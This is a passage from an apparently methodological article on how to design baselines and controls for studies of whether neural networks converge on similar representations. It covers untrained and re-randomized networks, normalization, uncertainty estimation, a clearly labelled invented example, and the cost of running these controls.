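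| Recalibrated normalization layers | The random weights | Outdated activation statistics | Does the baseline depend on a technical setting? |
| Training on scrambled or unrelated data | Architecture and optimization method | The original data or task | Does agreement depend on what the networks learned from? |
| Repeated seeds of one trained design | Architecture, data, task | The shared random start | How high can the score realistically go? |

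The last row is a ceiling instead of a null. A similarity measure may never reach its maximum in practice, even for networks that do the same thing, so a score of 0.5 indicates more similarity when the ceiling is 0.6 than when it is 0.9. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* reports debiased CKA of 0.90 to 0.94 between a network and a copy with different weights that computes exactly the same function, and 0.36 to 0.54 between different trained architectures.

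Training on permuted labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did, is the most demanding control in the table. It keeps the photographs, architecture and optimizer, so it should reveal any bias from the optimizer, which an untrained network can't. But memorizing random labels may lead to unusual representations, so a low score doesn't prove that the correct labels produced the original agreement. Training on a different real task is a useful second check.

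### "Untrained" can mean several networks

Researchers use the word "untrained" for several of these controls. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes running the saliency test either with new random weights or by shuffling a layer's trained weights. The two can behave differently. Suppose 1 percent of the weights in a trained layer are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. After a shuffle, a unit with 1,000 inputs depends on about ten of them. If researchers instead draw new weights from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the unit depends a little on all 1,000.

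Keeping the mean of the trained weights when re-randomizing networks can also create agreement between them. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each with an activation of 1, and its weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the weights have a mean of zero, as they usually do at initialization, the unit's weighted sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63. About half of such units would become more active as the overall activity of their inputs rises, and the other half less active. If researchers instead kept a trained mean of 0.002, the weighted sum would have a mean of 2, more than three standard deviations above zero. Nearly every unit would then become more active as overall input activity rises, so the units of two independently re-randomized networks would tend to correlate.

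When a control randomizes only part of a network, the parts that stay trained may still contribute to its score. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that process both pictures and text. Its control randomizes the weights of the language model and of the projector, the part that passes visual information to the language model. Under a noise condition, an alignment score ranged from 0.745 to 0.987 in four trained models and from 0.615 to 0.736 in their randomized versions. The paper attributes the high trained scores to the trained weights, but in one model randomization lowered the score only from 0.745 to 0.669. A fully random network would be needed to tell whether the remaining 0.669 comes from the architecture or from the parts that stayed trained.

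Normalization layers are easy to overlook. A batch-normalization layer subtracts each unit's average activation and divides by its standard deviation. During testing, it uses values stored during training. A network that has never run in training mode usually has placeholders, 0 for the average and 1 for the variance, so the layer leaves its inputs practically unchanged. Researchers can recalibrate the layer without changing any weights by passing images through the network to collect real averages. This choice affects results. The advantage of untrained networks at V1 that Leutenegger first reported came from networks with uncalibrated layers, and it also depended on how the analysis normalized the brain data.

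A study should specify which weights it randomized, the distribution it drew them from, and how it handled normalization. For a claim about everything a network learned, the natural baseline is the same network with fresh weights drawn from its original initialization scheme. It is also useful to test re-randomized and shuffled weights, because a result that holds under all three controls doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

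### Three scores from the same analysis

A convergence study should report three average scores: between trained networks, between untrained networks, and between trained and untrained networks. Mahner and colleagues reported all three. *Convergence Without Understanding* omits the third, so readers can't tell how much of the initial structure survived training.

All three scores should use the same set of inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* compares one measure on 25,000 inputs with a shuffled baseline computed on 2,048, and treats the resulting ratio as only indicative because the baseline depends on the number of inputs. Leutenegger recommends running the untrained control at the image resolution used in training, since a trained network may do badly on larger images only because it never saw any.

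The layer search must also be the same for trained and untrained networks. If researchers report the best of 1,024 layer pairs for trained networks but compare only the last layers of untrained ones, the search raises only the trained score. They should also report which layers gave the best match. Two untrained networks may match best in their first layers, where both are still close to the raw input, while trained networks match best in later ones. Reporting scores for each depth, instead of only the maximum, would show this difference.

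Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies to the choice of inputs. If every photograph of a beach is bright and every photograph of a forest is dark, trained and untrained networks will group them the same way, but for different reasons. A better set would include dark beaches and bright forests, so that learned categories and surface similarity predict different neighbors.

### Uncertainty over networks and inputs

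A convergence study needs more than one untrained network per design. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares networks with brain activity, repeated its random control with three more seeds. The results were especially stable for a vision transformer and varied more for two convolutional designs, ResNet and VGG. Overall, the gap between trained and random networks was larger than this variation, but a single seed could not have shown that.

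Pairs of networks are not independent observations, because each network appears in many pairs. Suppose ten networks form 45 pairs, and each pair's score is an overall average plus a contribution from each of its two networks. If these contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average score is 2 × 0.05/√10, or 0.032. Treating the 45 pairs as independent gives 0.011, about a third of the correct value. Researchers can avoid this error by resampling whole networks, dropping any pair that matches a network with itself, and recomputing the average each time.

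The choice of inputs also adds uncertainty. In Leutenegger's first study, the five seeds for each training method gave similar scores in the inferior temporal cortex, but the study couldn't establish any difference between methods there because the scores depended too much on which photographs were sampled. Error bars based only on seeds would have been misleadingly small. Resampling photographs with replacement distorts neighbor overlap, because a photograph drawn twice becomes its own nearest neighbor. Repeating the analysis on separate, equally sized sets of photographs avoids this.

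### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Six image classifiers with different designs have learned the ImageNet labels. For each classifier, the researchers also create three untrained versions, train one version on permuted labels, and train a second copy normally with a new seed. They choose the next-to-last layer in advance and measure how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbors the networks share, using a set of 1,024 photographs.

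| Comparison (invented data) | Mean overlap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted pairings | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trained with trained, different designs | 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Untrained with untrained, different designs | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| Trained with untrained, same design | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Trained with raw pixels | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Trained normally with trained on permuted labels, same design | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
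| Trained with trained, same design, different seeds | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The trained networks are clearly related, since 0.52 is far above 0.01. But their agreement is only 0.07 higher than that of the untrained ones, and if the two estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.16. The data therefore don't establish that training increased the amount of agreement.

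The controls do show that training changed what the networks agree on. On average, two trained networks share 5.2 of a photograph's ten neighbors, while a trained network shares only 1.5 with an untrained version of itself. At most 1.5 of the 5.2 can therefore be on the untrained network's list, so at least 3.7 are not. By the same reasoning, at least 4.0 are not among the photograph's neighbors by raw pixels, and at least 3.4 are not among its neighbors after training on permuted labels. Counting these neighbors directly would give exact figures instead of lower limits. CKA doesn't allow such a count, because it compares whole tables of similarities instead of lists of neighbors.

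A fair conclusion would be that the six classifiers share about half of their nearest neighbors on these photographs, roughly three quarters as many as two copies of one design share. Most of the shared neighbors appeared during training and depend on the correct labels. The networks don't clearly agree more than untrained ones do. Since all six learned the same labels from the same photographs, the result can't show that networks trained on other tasks or data would converge. It also gives no evidence that any individual units match.

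### Matching the control to the claim

Permuted pairings can show that two representations are related, but untrained networks are needed to show that the relation is learned. *Reason to Play* (2026) makes this point about an earlier comparison between game-playing models and brain activity, which had no randomly initialized control. It adds untrained versions of three Qwen 3.5 language models, and the trained versions predicted brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as well. That is a large gap, but a study should report the scores as well as the ratio, because scores of 0.064 and 0.010 have the same ratio as 0.64 and 0.10.

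Claims that networks learn the same features need more evidence than claims that their geometry is similar. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for readable features on trained and random language models. Part of the overall geometry also appeared in the random models, but most of the features didn't. In random versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold, an AUC of 0.75. In a random Mistral model, 11 did, which the paper connects to the model's smaller vocabulary. Measuring only the overall geometry would have missed most of what training changed. The study used a single seed, so the count of 11 could differ in another random Mistral.

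A study that claims two networks share individual units also needs a control that preserves the geometry of each layer's representations but mixes the units together, such as a random rotation. If the best unit matches are just as good after the rotation, the networks share a space but not individual units.

To claim that the networks share a feature, researchers should also specify the feature in advance, test it on new inputs, and check that it affects the output in both networks. If the claim extends to a shared model of the world, the networks also need to differ in their data and tasks.

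### The proposals of Méloux and colleagues

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A study should specify the behavior it wants to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation it will consider, and how it measures error. In their notation, an explanation e has the average error

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))],

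where q is a question about the network C, q(C) is the true answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation gives, and D measures the gap between them. A question might be how the output would change if a certain unit were switched off. Researchers should then report how much error remains in the best explanation, how uncertain the estimate is, and which alternatives the controls rule out.

They also want studies to check whether only one explanation fits, which random networks can't settle. Their example is a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. If one team reported A and another team, studying an exact copy of the network, reported B, the two networks would seem to work differently. Forcing A to 1 when the input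 is 0 rules out the explanation with only B, because it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Once the tests include such interventions on both units, only the explanation with both A and B predicts every output correctly.

Researchers in a convergence study therefore can't treat matching explanations as evidence of convergence, or conflicting ones as evidence against it, until they know how many explanations fit each network. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. They don't expect every paper to use their notation, and they exempt exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. They concede that their framework can't stop a researcher from choosing a task that favors a preferred explanation, though it would make the choice visible.

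### What the controls cost

Many of these controls take little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that random rotations, permuted labels for a probe and newly randomized blocks require no retraining of the network, and that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. If the score compares two networks, each draw should use a new pair, so 20 draws require 40 untrained networks. Such a test can show that trained networks agree more than untrained ones, but it would miss a case like the invented example, where trained networks agree about as much as untrained ones but share different neighbors. In that case, the number of shared neighbors missing from the untrained networks' lists would be a better statistic.

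Searching across layers can require a lot of computation. Fourteen language models with three untrained versions each give 819 untrained pairs of different designs. If every model has 32 layers, a full search requires about 839,000 layer comparisons, and calibration with 199 shuffles multiplies that by 200. Choosing a few layers in advance removes most of this computation, along with the inflation that the search causes.

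Controls that require training are much more expensive. Training a large language model from a second seed costs as much as training the first, and so does training one on scrambled text. Researchers who can't afford this can run the full set of controls on smaller models, as long as they don't assume that the ceiling or the effect of the data is the same at larger sizes. They can still test untrained versions of the large models, since creating one takes only random numbers and a description of the architecture. If a developer hasn't published the initialization scheme, researchers can try several plausible ones and report whether the result changes.
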